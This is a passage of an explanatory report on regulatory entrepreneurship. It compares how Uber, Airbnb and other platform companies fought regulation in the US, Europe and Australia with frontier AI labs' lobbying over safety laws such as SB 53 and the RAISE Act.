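# What platform companies' fights over regulation suggest about frontier AI labs' political strategy

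## What is regulatory entrepreneurship, and why compare AI labs with platform companies?

Regulatory entrepreneurship is a business strategy in which a company enters a market where the law is unclear or hostile and plans from the start to change that law. Two American law professors, Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, coined the term, and their paper *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) applies it to companies for which changing the law is "a significant part of the business plan". Their examples include the ride-hailing company Uber, the short-let site Airbnb, the carmaker Tesla and the fantasy-sports site DraftKings.

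Uber and Airbnb are also platform companies, meaning their services connect groups of users, such as riders with drivers or guests with hosts. Social-media companies are platform companies too, because they connect people who post with people who read. Many of these firms grew faster than governments updated the rules for their industries, and then campaigned to shape the new rules. They won much of what they wanted in the United States, but met bans, court defeats and strict new laws in Europe, Australia and some cities.

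Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now fighting over regulation too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have a large stake in how governments write safety law, and at least one of the people involved previously did similar work for a platform company. In the draft of their article, Barry and Pollman (2016) listed Chris Lehane at Airbnb among the political strategists whom young companies had put in key jobs. In 2025, Lehane wrote to the governor of California as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

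### Lobbying, arbitrage and changing the law

Ordinary lobbying is mostly defensive. American companies and business associations reported spending about $2.6 billion on lobbying in 2012, by a count that Barry and Pollman cite. Typically, an established firm lobbies to protect a business that is already legal and profitable. US carmakers, for example, fought fuel-efficiency rules that would raise their costs, but they did not start their companies with a plan to change the law.

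Tesla came closer to doing that. Its founders concluded that independent dealers had little reason to promote electric cars, so they decided to sell directly to buyers, which many states forbade. The laws protecting dealers were more than fifty years old and had survived several attempts by the big carmakers to scale them back. The founders knew from the start that Tesla could not fully succeed without changing those laws.

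The term "regulatory entrepreneurship" can describe one line of business rather than a whole company. Google, for example, needed a change in the law for its self-driving cars but not for its search engine. The written law doesn't have to change if the authorities credibly promise not to enforce it. Barry and Pollman admit that the boundary is a matter of degree, since almost every firm would like some law to be different.

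Regulatory entrepreneurship differs from regulatory arbitrage, a term Pollman (2019) uses in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* for arranging a business to exploit gaps or differences between laws. A company engaged in arbitrage adapts to existing law instead of trying to change it. Facebook did this when it shifted responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its US headquarters, where privacy law was looser. The scooter company Bird could not rely on arbitrage, because staying in friendly cities would have kept it too small. It went back to cities where it had run into trouble and, with its users' support, pressed officials for new rules. Omari Simmons, who reviewed the 2017 article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, thought the two strategies could be hard to tell apart in practice. Uber, for example, pushed for new taxi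 rules while also structuring its contracts to keep drivers from counting as employees.

By this test, much of AI labs' political activity looks more like the carmakers' than Tesla's. Selling access to a chatbot was legal in most places when the labs began, though the legality of training on copyrighted text was less clear, and many of the safety laws they contest are new or still in draft. Because the labs started from a different legal position than the platforms, the comparison is mainly about tactics and how governments and the public respond to them.

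### The three tactics

Pollman and Barry document three tactics that set these companies apart from conventional lobbyists.

The companies operate in legal grey areas, or simply break the law, and ask for forgiveness later. New technology helps because a firm can argue that the people who wrote an old statute could not have had its service in mind. The firm cares less about whether the argument is right than about whether it delays enforcement. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen recounted a lawyer's advice that several regulators would fight over who had authority over bitcoin and that investors should "sneak through the fight". *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) takes a more favourable view and finds overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in the same conduct.

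They also try to grow "too big to ban" before lawmakers can stop them. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, argued that Airbnb would become a viable global business before its opponents could react, debate a law, pass it and begin enforcing it. A company using this strategy is willing to lose money on each customer, as Uber did when it cut fares below what it paid its drivers, because each new customer will complain if the service disappears. DraftKings and its rival FanDuel each spent more than $100 million on television advertising and were signing up tens of thousands of users a day before New York's attorney general ordered them to stop in November 2015. Both responded by citing their hundreds of thousands of players in the state.

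Another tactic is user mobilisation, in which a company gets its customers to press lawmakers on its behalf. FanDuel collected more than 145,000 petition signatures in about two weeks. Airbnb announced clubs of hosts and guests in 100 US cities to campaign against limits on short lets, and Uber put petitions inside its app. The tactic works mostly by reducing the effort of writing to a legislator. An app that has its user's address can let them send a message to the right office with one tap.

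Barry and Pollman connect this to an old theory of regulation known as "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists supported restrictions on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because legal sellers were competition. The Baptists made the cause respectable while the bootleggers worked behind the scenes. Uber and Airbnb had no existing allies with a moral argument, so they recruited some from among their users, such as drivers supporting families and hosts who could not otherwise pay the rent.

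All of this came on top of normal lobbying. Tesla spent over half a million dollars a year on lobbyists in Texas alone.

### When the tactics work

Some of the conditions concern the business, which should be able to add users quickly and cheaply, be in frequent contact with them, and serve both rich and poor. Affluent users matter because, in the studies that Barry and Pollman rely on, US policy is most likely to change when high earners want it to. Poorer users are better publicity for the company. Start-ups have an edge over older firms because they have no established profits to risk and their investors will tolerate years of losses.

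AI chatbots share many of these traits. They spread fast and people in every income group use them, though each conversation takes more computing power than matching a driver with a rider. It is less clear that chatbot users would fight for the company, because an Uber driver stood to lose hundreds of dollars a week or more, while most chatbot users have far less at stake.

The other conditions concern the law's penalties and which level of government made it. The threat of prison deters companies more than civil fines, which they can treat as a business expense. Payment start-ups, for example, behaved more cautiously in states where running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony. City and state laws are easier to fight than national ones, partly because politics costs less at those levels. Candidates for mayor of New York had raised about $35 million between them two months before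 the 2013 election, while each presidential campaign in 2012 raised roughly a billion. A company can also choose which cities and states to fight in, and if it loses in some, it can keep operating in the others.

This strategy works poorly in court, because judges don't decide cases based on petitions. The music-sharing service Napster and the television-streaming service Aereo both fought national copyright law in federal court and went bankrupt. Some companies have won at the national level. Makers of video recorders won at the US Supreme Court, and Federal Express got Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977, about a year after it began lobbying hard, though it had a good deal of luck.

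These conditions deserve some caution because Barry and Pollman inferred them from a modest number of famous American cases and were writing in early 2016, when Uber was winning nearly everywhere that Americans were watching. They give a reasoned account of why certain firms had succeeded so far, but not a tested prediction of which firms will succeed.

### Some terms from politics

Issue salience is how much attention voters and the press give a question. In the conventional picture, corporate influence depends on low salience, because lobbyists get quiet access to officials and settle the details out of public view. Regulatory entrepreneurs often try to draw as much attention as they can, which is a good plan only while the public supports them.

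Regulatory capture also works best on low-salience issues. Capture means that officials make or apply rules to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It happens partly because the industry's gains are concentrated while everyone else's losses are spread thin. Barry and Pollman give the example of occupational licensing. Utah required nearly two years of school, costing about $16,000, before a person could braid hair for money. Existing practitioners had a strong incentive to defend such rules, and almost nobody else would choose a candidate based on them.

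Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. A US state can preempt its cities, and Congress can preempt the states. California's main AI safety law blocks newer local rules on frontier developers, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. In December 2025 President Trump pursued preemption without a vote in Congress. He ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as the law firm DWT reported in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

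A company that seeks preemption is usually venue shifting, which means moving a dispute to whichever government, court or agency seems most likely to give it a good result. A company can also move a dispute to a lower level of government. Gizmodo, drawing on Politico, reported that Lehane has called OpenAI's effort to get similar laws passed in enough states to approximate a national one "reverse federalism".

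A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It can buy advertisements for or against them, which need not mention the issue its donors care about.

### What AI safety regulation consists of

Safety regulation here means binding rules intended to prevent serious harm from AI models, such as duties to test a model, disclose its risks, report incidents or withhold release. It leaves out most law on copyright, privacy and children's use of chatbots, although the same companies lobby on those as well. Three statutes matter most:

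- The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.
- California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) summarised it.
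- New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and in September 2026 California added a framework for outside auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The American statutes rely heavily on disclosure. Brookings, the Washington think tank, says California's approach starts with transparency and gathers evidence for later rules.

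### The question, and three outcomes to keep apart

Which lobbying and public-positioning strategies by AI labs are likely to weaken safety regulation, or to provoke rules that are strict but badly aimed? To answer this from the platform fights, we need to look at how each one changed the law as well as who won, because a company can do very well out of a campaign that leaves the law weaker, stricter or just worse. Pollman made a similar point in *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, a 2023 interview with The Regulatory Review, saying that one can judge a campaign by whether the company got the legal change it wanted, or by whether consumers and others are better off in the long run.

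The firm's result is whether it can operate, how much that costs, and how much competition it faces. Strictness is how much the rules demand and how heavily the state punishes violations, in practice as well as on paper. Fit is how well the rules reach the companies and conduct that could cause the harm without needlessly burdening many others.

Tesla's victory in New Jersey shows that a company can get what it needs from a law without changing the rules for its competitors. The 2015 law let Tesla sell directly from up to four locations, but the exemption covered only zero-emission vehicle makers licensed by the state before 2014, which in effect meant Tesla alone. Every other manufacturer faced the same restrictions as before. If the dealer laws were bad policy, they remained so, and one of their more effective opponents now had less reason to fight them. A rule can also be very strict while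 addressing hardly any harm, as Utah's hair-braiding rule was.

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act show the same distinction between strictness and fit in AI law. They made the law less strict by cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They also changed the law's fit by making the heaviest duties depend on annual revenue above $500 million instead of on computing power. A revenue test spares small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and a developer with a powerful model and few sales would escape the duty to publish a safety framework.

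Public support does not settle whether a rule fits. Barry and Pollman regard broad support as decent evidence that a legal change is a good one, except when the harm falls on people outside the jurisdiction, as when a town votes to pollute a river that flows to its neighbours, or when people lack the information to judge what they are giving up. Catastrophic AI risk seems to fall under both exceptions, because an engineered disease would spread beyond California and very few users can tell whether a model would help someone make one.

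Cause is also hard to establish. Backlash here means stricter law, enforcement or organised opposition that arises at least partly because of a company's own conduct. A harsh statute that follows an aggressive campaign may be backlash, or legislators might have passed it anyway. Gabriagues, in *Regulatory and Institutional Entrepreneurship*, argues that these campaigns are part of a wider network of efforts to change institutions, so a company may deserve less credit or blame than the order of events suggests.

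## How did ride-hailing companies win in the United States, and what did it cost them?

Uber and its smaller rival Lyft won by starting service in cities whose taxi laws seemed to forbid it, signing up large numbers of riders and drivers, and then persuading state legislatures to overrule the cities. By 2019, ride-hailing was legal in 49 states. The companies spent money on fines, lobbying and campaigns, and some states imposed stricter safety rules than they wanted. Uber defeated a proposed limit on its growth in New York City in 2015, but the city imposed one three years later.

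### From illegal entry to state law

American cities regulated taxis closely, and many limited their number by requiring each cab to carry a medallion, a permit that owners could sell. Lyft and another start-up, Sidecar, were the first to let unregistered drivers carry passengers in their own cars. At the time, Uber worked only with registered limousine drivers, and it lobbied local governments to prosecute its rivals, as the law professor Michael Kang recounts in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". In 2012 Uber launched the same kind of service, UberX, and adopted its rivals' legal argument that a company connecting drivers with riders through an app was not a taxi company.

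Subsidised fares brought in customers quickly. Uber grew from 60 cities worldwide to 250 between 2013 and 2014. It told drivers to ignore official warnings and paid their fines. It also built software called Greyball, which identified government officials and hid Uber's cars from them in the app.

Taxi drivers protested, and many cities took their side. In *By the People and for the People*, Wen, Walker and Yue (2025) counted 130 local bans in 64 US cities between 2009 and 2019. Their count is broad and includes penalties for ignoring a ban and cases where a company left after a city announced new rules.

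In Miami-Dade County, passengers had to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a high minimum fare. Uber put more than 10,000 drivers on the road anyway. Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million in fines there, according to Hughes in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*. In January 2016 the chair of the county commission, a former taxi driver, sponsored a bill that Uber said would force it out. Uber emailed its customers, and the chair's office was soon getting five to ten calls an hour. He withdrew the bill within days, and an ordinance that Uber supported won its first vote by 10 to 2.

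Winning one city didn't settle the law in the next, so the companies turned to the states, where a single law could preempt every local ban and taxi rule. Uber aimed its in-app petitions at state legislators, and in 2016 it had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states. The Regulatory Review's *Uber and Lyft Lobby Their Way to Deregulation and Preemption* (2018) reports that Uber and Lyft together had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. In four years, the two companies won protective laws in 41 states.

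That account draws on the National Employment Law Project's *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by labour advocates strongly opposed to the laws. Supporters reasonably argued that car journeys often cross city boundaries and that a company might otherwise face hundreds of rulebooks. A later count by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that also sides with labour, found 44 states with laws meant to stop local governments from regulating ride-hailing or setting standards for drivers' pay and conditions. It also found 34 states with laws that defined drivers as non-employees or excluded them from some employment protections.

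### New York's cap, defeated and then passed

In the summer of 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio and his allies on the city council proposed limiting ride-hailing companies' growth to 1% during a year-long traffic study. WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015) reported that Uber already had 2 million members in the city and was adding 25,000 a week. Even so, Uber's lobbyist warned that the company would probably lose, as Josh Mohrer, who ran Uber in New York, recalled in City & State New York's *The rise and fall of the asshole startup*.

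Uber added a "de Blasio's Uber" feature to its app, which showed the 25-minute waits it said riders would face under the cap. Uber's television advertisements argued that the cap would hurt nonwhite New Yorkers. Some of the consultants behind the advertisements had beaten the mayor a year earlier in a fight over charter schools. Governor Andrew Cuomo opposed the cap, and support for it on the council declined.

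The two sides reached a deal on the eve of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015). The city shelved the cap and settled for a four-month study. Uber agreed to provide extra data and maintain roughly its current growth rate, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Statement from First Deputy Mayor Anthony Shorris* (2015). Bradley Tusk, who advised Uber during the fight, said in Kellogg Insight's *How Uber Took Manhattan* (2017) that a win in New York would discourage similar rules elsewhere. He worried less about Uber's image because he thought customers would stay as long as the product was good.

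The number of vehicles working with Uber in New York grew from about 21,000 in July 2015 to about 77,000 by the end of 2018. In August 2018 the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new for-hire vehicle licences for a year. It also set minimum pay for drivers. WRAL's *3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles*, a New York Times report from that week, describes how the politics had changed since 2015. At least six taxi drivers had killed themselves in a few months, and friends and relatives blamed the difficulty of earning a living among so many cars. Uber had faced complaints about discrimination and a #DeleteUber campaign. It campaigned against the cap with civil-rights leaders, more gently than in 2015. Cuomo did not oppose the cap this time, and the council's speaker, Corey Johnson, said he had been wrong to oppose it in 2015.

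This was partly a backlash against Uber, which had relied on public goodwill in 2015 and had since lost much of it through its own conduct. But the city also had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles by then, up from 63,000, and a better-behaved company might well have faced the same cap.

Uber still did better than if it had lost the first time, because it got three years of growth and the 2018 law left existing cars on the road. The city had wanted to study the effects of that growth before allowing it, but instead froze the fleet afterward, which did less to limit traffic and made it harder for new companies to compete. Bruce Schaller, a former deputy transport commissioner, told City & State that "this is something that works once," and thought other companies would struggle to repeat the approach.

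### Austin: losing the vote and winning the state

Austin's council required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft said their name-based checks were enough, while city officials saw fingerprints as an extra layer of security. A group backed by the companies gathered 65,000 signatures in three weeks to force a public vote on the rule, according to the TV station WTSP. The companies spent more than $8 million, according to Fortune's *Here's Why Uber and Lyft May Leave Austin* (2016). Their opponents spent just over $100,000.

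Both companies threatened to leave if they lost, and Uber's app offered a horse-drawn carriage to mock a councillor's "19th century regulations". In May 2016, the companies' proposal failed by 56% to 44% on a turnout of about 17% (Austin Monitor, *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated*, 2016). The Texas Tribune (2016) reported 38,539 votes in favour, so the companies spent more than $200 per supporting vote.

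Uber and Lyft pulled out two days later. The threat to leave had worked in Miami because people there relied on the service, but three-quarters of Austin's residents commuted by car. Smaller companies that accepted the fingerprint rule moved in, and surveys found that most residents managed without much trouble.

The companies then won at the state level. On 29 May 2017 Governor Greg Abbott signed a law to end what his office called "a patchwork of local regulations" (*Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies*, 2017). Both companies were back in Austin the same day, The Texas Tribune reported. The voters' decision had lasted just over a year. The companies lost a year of business in one city by leaving, but venue shifting got them a law that covered all of Texas.

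### California and Proposition 22

California's fight was about employment. Assembly Bill 5, signed in September 2019, made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who lack many of the protections employees have. Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies responded with a ballot measure, Proposition 22, which classified their drivers as contractors and gave them a limited set of benefits. It also prevented cities and counties from writing their own rules on several matters, including driver licensing. A campaign spokesman said companies could not work with separate requirements in 58 counties and more than 480 cities, according to Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*. Opponents said the clause was meant to stop local governments from protecting workers.

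Supporters of California's Proposition 22 reported $202.9 million in contributions and opponents $19.7 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020). No ballot measure in the state had ever cost more. The measure passed in November 2020 with nearly 10 million votes, about 58% of the total, according to Fox Rothschild's *Proposition 22 Survives* (2024). Supporters had raised about $20 for each yes vote, a tenth of the amount in Austin. The companies outspent their opponents by about ten to one in California, where they won, and by about eighty to one in Austin, where they lost, so money alone does not explain the results.

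A group of drivers sued, arguing that the measure unlawfully limited the legislature's power to give them workers' compensation and the right to organise. An appeal court upheld most of it in March 2023 but struck out a provision defining what counted as an amendment (California Workplace Law Blog, *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22 as Constitutional*, 2024). The state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the drivers' contractor status in July 2024. It left another challenge undecided, in effect returning the matter to the legislature (At the Lectern, *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22*, 2024).

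With Proposition 22, the companies won what mattered most to them, which was keeping their business model. They spent more than $200 million and conceded some benefits to drivers.

### Did mobilising users work?

Famous cases like these can support almost any theory of what works. Wen and colleagues instead compared all 50 states from 2012 to 2019 to see whether those where Uber mobilised its users ended up with different laws. This gave them 400 observations, one for each state in each year.

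The study recorded a user campaign in any year when the companies asked users to sign an online petition to the state government. This happened in about a tenth of the state-years, and Uber ran every campaign. The study measured lobbying by the companies' share of all lobbyists registered in the state.

For the results, they looked at when a state first passed a law allowing ride-hailing and how strict its rules for protecting users were. Strictness was a count from zero to four, with one point for each of these requirements:

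- more insurance than the companies had agreed with insurers in March 2015
- fingerprint checks on drivers
- an extra commercial licence
- a yearly vehicle inspection by a third party

The companies opposed all four because each raised costs or slowed recruitment. Riders had reason to want them, since there were 395 alleged incidents of sexual harassment and 102 alleged assaults involving Uber and Lyft drivers in 2014 and 2015.

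A Cox model estimated how different factors changed the rate at which states legalised ride-hailing. A Poisson model, which is designed for counts, estimated how they changed the number of strict rules. Strictness can be measured only once a state has a ride-hailing law, so the Poisson model used 220 state-years. Both models adjusted for taxi protests, taxi lobbying, local bans, Republican control of the state, income, population and several other factors.

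Both models work on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient *b* converts to a multiple of *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *b*. A multiple of 1.76 means 76% more, and 0.80 means 20% less. User campaigns either happened or did not, so their coefficients convert directly. For lobbying, the usual comparison is a rise of one standard deviation, a typical difference between state-years. Here that was 0.76 of a percentage point in the companies' share of lobbyists, so the coefficient must be multiplied by 0.76 before it is converted.

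| Tactic and result | *b* | Conversion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| User campaign, legalisation | 1.555 | *e*^1.555 ≈ 4.7 | 4.7 times the rate |
| User campaign, strictness | 0.563 | *e*^0.563 ≈ 1.76 | 76% more strict rules |
| Lobbying, legalisation | 0.489 | *e*^(0.489 × 0.76) ≈ 1.45 | 45% higher rate |
| Lobbying, strictness | −0.294 | *e*^(−0.294 × 0.76) ≈ 0.80 | 20% fewer strict rules |

So user campaigns went with faster legalisation and stricter safety rules, while lobbying went with faster legalisation and looser ones.

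The 76% difference is small in absolute terms because strict rules were rare. By 2019, 14 states required outside inspections, 10 required extra insurance, 10 required an extra licence and five required fingerprints. States with legal ride-hailing therefore averaged about 0.8 strict rules each, and 76% more would be about 1.4. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error of 0.203 makes it consistent with anything from about 18% to about 160% more.

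The 4.7 should also be read with some caution, because the Cox model appears to include years after a state had already legalised, which a standard analysis of this kind would exclude. The direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size.

Uber also chose where to campaign. It may have turned to its users in the states where it was in most trouble, and those states might have passed strict rules anyway. Wen and colleagues tried to correct for this by using protests by Airbnb hosts as an instrument, meaning something that predicts where Uber campaigned but does not otherwise affect ride-hailing law. Airbnb had started at about the same time as Uber, run into bans in similar places and mobilised its own users, but it was fighting over different bills in different committees. The researchers used the protests to predict Uber's campaigns and added the unexplained remainder to their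 main models, a technique called a control function.

This only works if the politics of short-term rentals and ride-hailing are separate. Wen and colleagues make no causal claim because they acknowledge that the two industries' results in the legislature may be connected. These were the two biggest industries in the sharing economy, and a state that was suspicious of one might have been suspicious of both.

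### Why might user campaigns lead to stricter rules?

Wen and colleagues tested four explanations. One is that a flood of messages reminds politicians that voters are watching. If so, campaigns should matter more where elections are close. User campaigns did have a stronger link with both legalisation and strictness where the two parties held similar numbers of seats. Political competition made no clear difference to the effect of lobbying.

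Another explanation is that campaigns attract press coverage, which then turns to assaults and crashes. In states with more news reports about ride-hailing safety, campaigns did less to speed up legalisation and were more strongly linked to strict rules. But the researchers counted reports from the previous year, so their test shows that campaigns went worse for companies where safety was already in the news, not that the campaigns caused the coverage.

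They also considered whether companies had accepted strict rules in exchange for becoming legal. They rejected this explanation because the link did not disappear for rules passed after legalisation. In the same test, however, more lobbying went with stricter rules. Perhaps the companies hired lobbyists where legislators were already planning new rules. Whatever the reason, the finding that lobbying loosens rules is less solid than the main result suggests.

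The last explanation is that users "go rogue" and ask for things the company does not want. A rider might have written, for example, that she wanted Uber to stay but also wanted safer drivers. Uber let users edit their message to legislators in 54% of its campaigns, and those campaigns were associated with about twice as many strict rules (*b* = 0.758). Campaigns in which users could only send Uber's own text had no clear link with strictness (*b* = 0.200), although legalisation still came faster.

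Nobody has read the messages to check this appealing explanation. The estimate for fixed-text campaigns is also too imprecise to rule out an effect nearly as large as the one for editable campaigns. If users' demands were driving the result, one might expect the number of signatures to matter. It did not, though the researchers had to piece the counts together from archived websites and news reports.

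Uber's petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, but the company kept hiring lobbyists. Wen and colleagues suggest that Uber may have learned the downside of mobilising users. It may also have had few states left to persuade. According to The Texas Tribune, 41 other states had comprehensive ride-hailing laws when Texas passed its own in 2017.

The lobbying result is more worrying for people who care about safety rules. Companies and riders both wanted ride-hailing to be legal, so a public campaign helped. They disagreed about insurance and driver checks, and on those issues the companies seem to have done better when the public was not involved.

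### Was it wrong to break the law?

Hughes argues that breaking a business law in order to change it is presumptively unethical in a democracy, even when the law is bad. Every company depends on other people respecting its legal rights to its money, offices and equipment. Business regulations are part of the same system of rights, because they set the terms on which competitors may use their own property. A taxi owner who pays for a medallion has a legal right to compete only with others who follow the rules. A company that ignores those rules violates the taxi owner's right while expecting the law to protect its own property.

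Uber could answer that it would also accept lawbreaking by others who were trying to reform an unjust law. Hughes replies with the example of Jane, who thinks the public should be free to walk across private land. She starts trespassing and encourages others to join her. Trespass law is hard to enforce, so a small minority can make it meaningless even if landowners persuade most of the public to support it. Jane might be right about the law, but she has taken away her opponents' say in it.

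Hughes concludes that a business must obey a regulation when three conditions hold:

- it relies on large or complicated property rights of its own
- well-informed people can reasonably think the regulation is just
- the political process gives people a real chance to change it

Few democracies fully meet the last condition, so Hughes adds that a company with enough money or connections to get a hearing should use the political process, even if poorer citizens are shut out of it. Plainly unjust laws, such as those requiring racial segregation, are an exception.

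Philadelphia is a hard case for this view. The agency that regulated taxis there had a reputation for patronage, and medallion owners strongly influenced it. Hughes accepts that Uber may have been entitled to start in 2014, when it was unclear whether the taxi rules applied. A court ruled in 2015 that they did, and Uber carried on. By then it had hired David Plouffe, a former senior aide to Barack Obama, so it could hardly claim to lack political access. Hughes also points out that the state legislature changed the law in 2016, which suggests that it would have listened earlier. The 2016 change is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then Uber had the support of riders it had gained over two years in Philadelphia, many of them illegally.

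Kang sees more democratic value in the same conduct. Few people paid attention to taxi law before Uber, which benefited existing taxi companies. The price of a New York medallion fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 by 2016, which suggests how much the old limits on competition had been worth to medallion owners. If Uber had waited for permission, regulators might have refused it before the public had tried the service. By starting without permission, Uber created what Kang calls a "quasi-referendum", in which people could judge the service from experience and tell their politicians what they thought.

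Kang does not think this argument excuses everything. It applies only where elected governments make the decision. Companies can also lose. Electric-scooter firms copied Uber's approach, but much of the public disliked having scooters all over the pavement. Airbnb lost support in New York as residents came to blame it for rising rents.

Wen and colleagues' results partly support Kang. When Uber involved the public, states tended to legalise the service and also protect its users, which is roughly what riders wanted. Austin is harder to fit into his account. The companies lost a referendum there and the state then overruled the voters, which Kang mentions only in a footnote. Using the service also teaches riders little about its harms to others, such as congestion or taxi drivers' lost income. By the time New York's council acted, the city had tens of thousands more cars on its streets.

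## Why did the same approach fail for ride-hailing in Europe and Australia?

Uber launched a service with unlicensed drivers in Western Europe in 2014 and withdrew it from most of the region within about two years. Courts and transport ministries enforced the existing taxi laws before the service had enough users to defend it. Uber stayed in most of these countries by switching to licensed drivers. "Failed" describes Australia less well, because every state and territory there had legalised Uber's cheap service by 2018. Uber later paid a large legal settlement in Australia and became subject to a new law on gig work.

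### UberPop and the Dutch taxi law

UberPop was the European version of America's UberX, in which unlicensed drivers used their own cars. In Europe, Uber uses the name UberX for cheap rides with licensed drivers.

*Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy* (Pelzer, Frenken and Boon) traces UberPop in the Netherlands from its launch in July 2014 to its closure in November 2015. It draws on 322 newspaper articles and interviews with civil servants, taxi representatives and the junior minister responsible for taxis. Uber never gave the researchers an interview, so its side comes from its public statements.

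The Netherlands had opened its taxi market to new drivers in 2000, so Uber could not attack a closed market as easily as it did in New York. A Dutch taxi driver had to pass an exam and have no criminal record. The car needed blue number plates, a taximeter and an on-board computer that recorded its routes and the driver's hours.

Uber started there in 2012 with UberBlack, which offered smarter cars and licensed drivers in suits for about 20% more than a normal taxi. UberBlack broke a few minor rules, such as the one requiring printed receipts, but the ministry tolerated it and the national taxi association liked some of Uber's ideas. UberPop ended that goodwill. Officials called it illegal from the first day, and a court agreed in December 2014.

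Uber kept operating and paid its drivers' fines, but the drivers still risked a criminal record. In early 2015 taxi drivers chased and threatened UberPop drivers in several cities. The ministry increased enforcement, and in March investigators raided Uber's Amsterdam headquarters.

Uber campaigned throughout. It argued that the taxi law was unclear and out of date, and that UberPop was a form of ride-sharing that would let city-dwellers give up their cars. It invited members of parliament to a breakfast briefing two months after the launch. It sent the infrastructure ministry a legal template taken directly from the United States. The airline KLM and the bank ABN signed partnerships with Uber, then dropped them as the December court case approached. About 16,000 people signed a petition to legalise UberPop, but the petition had little effect.

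The government changed the law in May 2015. It abolished the taximeter and the printed receipt but kept the licence, the blue plates and the on-board computer, so UberPop was still illegal. Parliament then voted to let cities run experiments exempt from the usual rules, most likely because Uber had lobbied for them, but by February 2019 no city had tried one with UberPop. The looser law that Uber had helped bring about mainly benefited the existing taxi companies, which were delighted to be rid of some expensive rules.

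Pelzer and colleagues think Uber relied too much on what they call pragmatic legitimacy, or support from people who benefit from a service. Passengers liked the low fares, but Uber never convinced the ministry that UberPop was anything other than an illegal taxi service. Officials refused to write new rules with a company that was still breaking the old ones. In the talks that took place, Uber kept demanding an end to both the licence and the computer, until the civil servants gave up on the company. Pelzer and colleagues suggest that Uber might have been allowed to help write the new rules if it had suspended UberPop after losing in court.

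They also blame Uber for using all its tactics at once, before it had made a public case for the service. This seems unlikely to have been decisive, because Uber did much the same in American cities and won. Local conditions probably mattered more. Many people in Amsterdam cycle or take public transport, which made it harder for drivers to find enough passengers. The government had heavily subsidised the on-board computers and did not want to admit that they were unnecessary. Taxi drivers also wanted to keep the computers, because few amateurs would install one in a family car.

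### Why Germany and Sweden responded differently from the United States

Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, compared the United States, Germany and Sweden to find out why Uber had met such different responses. She interviewed the groups involved and collected 631 newspaper articles about disputes over the company, published up to June 2016. She recorded which issues and participants each article mentioned.

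Taxi rules, public transport and party politics do not explain well why Uber fared differently across these countries. American and German cities both limited the number of taxis before Uber arrived, yet Uber prospered in the United States and nearly disappeared from Germany. Sweden started with looser taxi rules than the United States and ended with stricter ones. Good public transport did not stop Uber in Sweden or New York, so it is a weak explanation for Uber's trouble in Germany. The main parties within each country mostly agreed with each other about Uber.

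According to Thelen, Uber caused a different political argument in each country, and each argument united a different set of groups. In the United States the argument was about consumer choice, which helped Uber turn its customers against local taxi companies. Disputes over drivers' employment status mostly went to the courts, where they dragged on while Uber grew.

German taxi companies had three national associations and moved quickly. UberPop began in Berlin in April 2014. It reached Hamburg in July and was under an injunction within days. In September a court issued a nationwide injunction at the request of Taxi Deutschland, a taxi-booking service. Taxi companies ran sting operations to catch UberPop drivers, who faced enormous fines. A Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015.

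This stopped Uber from building the user base that had protected it in America. Few Germans were willing to drive for UberPop, so passengers faced long waits even in Munich, and cities had no reason to compete for the service. The dispute also stayed in the courts, which treated it as a technical question about the taxi law. The taxi industry appeared in 58% of the German articles, and no other group appeared in more than 11%.

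German taxi companies presented themselves as part of the public transport system and Uber as a rich foreign company that ignored the law. The conservative transport minister and the Social Democratic labour minister both criticised Uber. But the head of the competition authority welcomed its arrival, and the European Commission said bans should be a last resort. German unions mostly stayed out of the dispute, because the courts had stopped UberPop before drivers' working conditions became a major issue.

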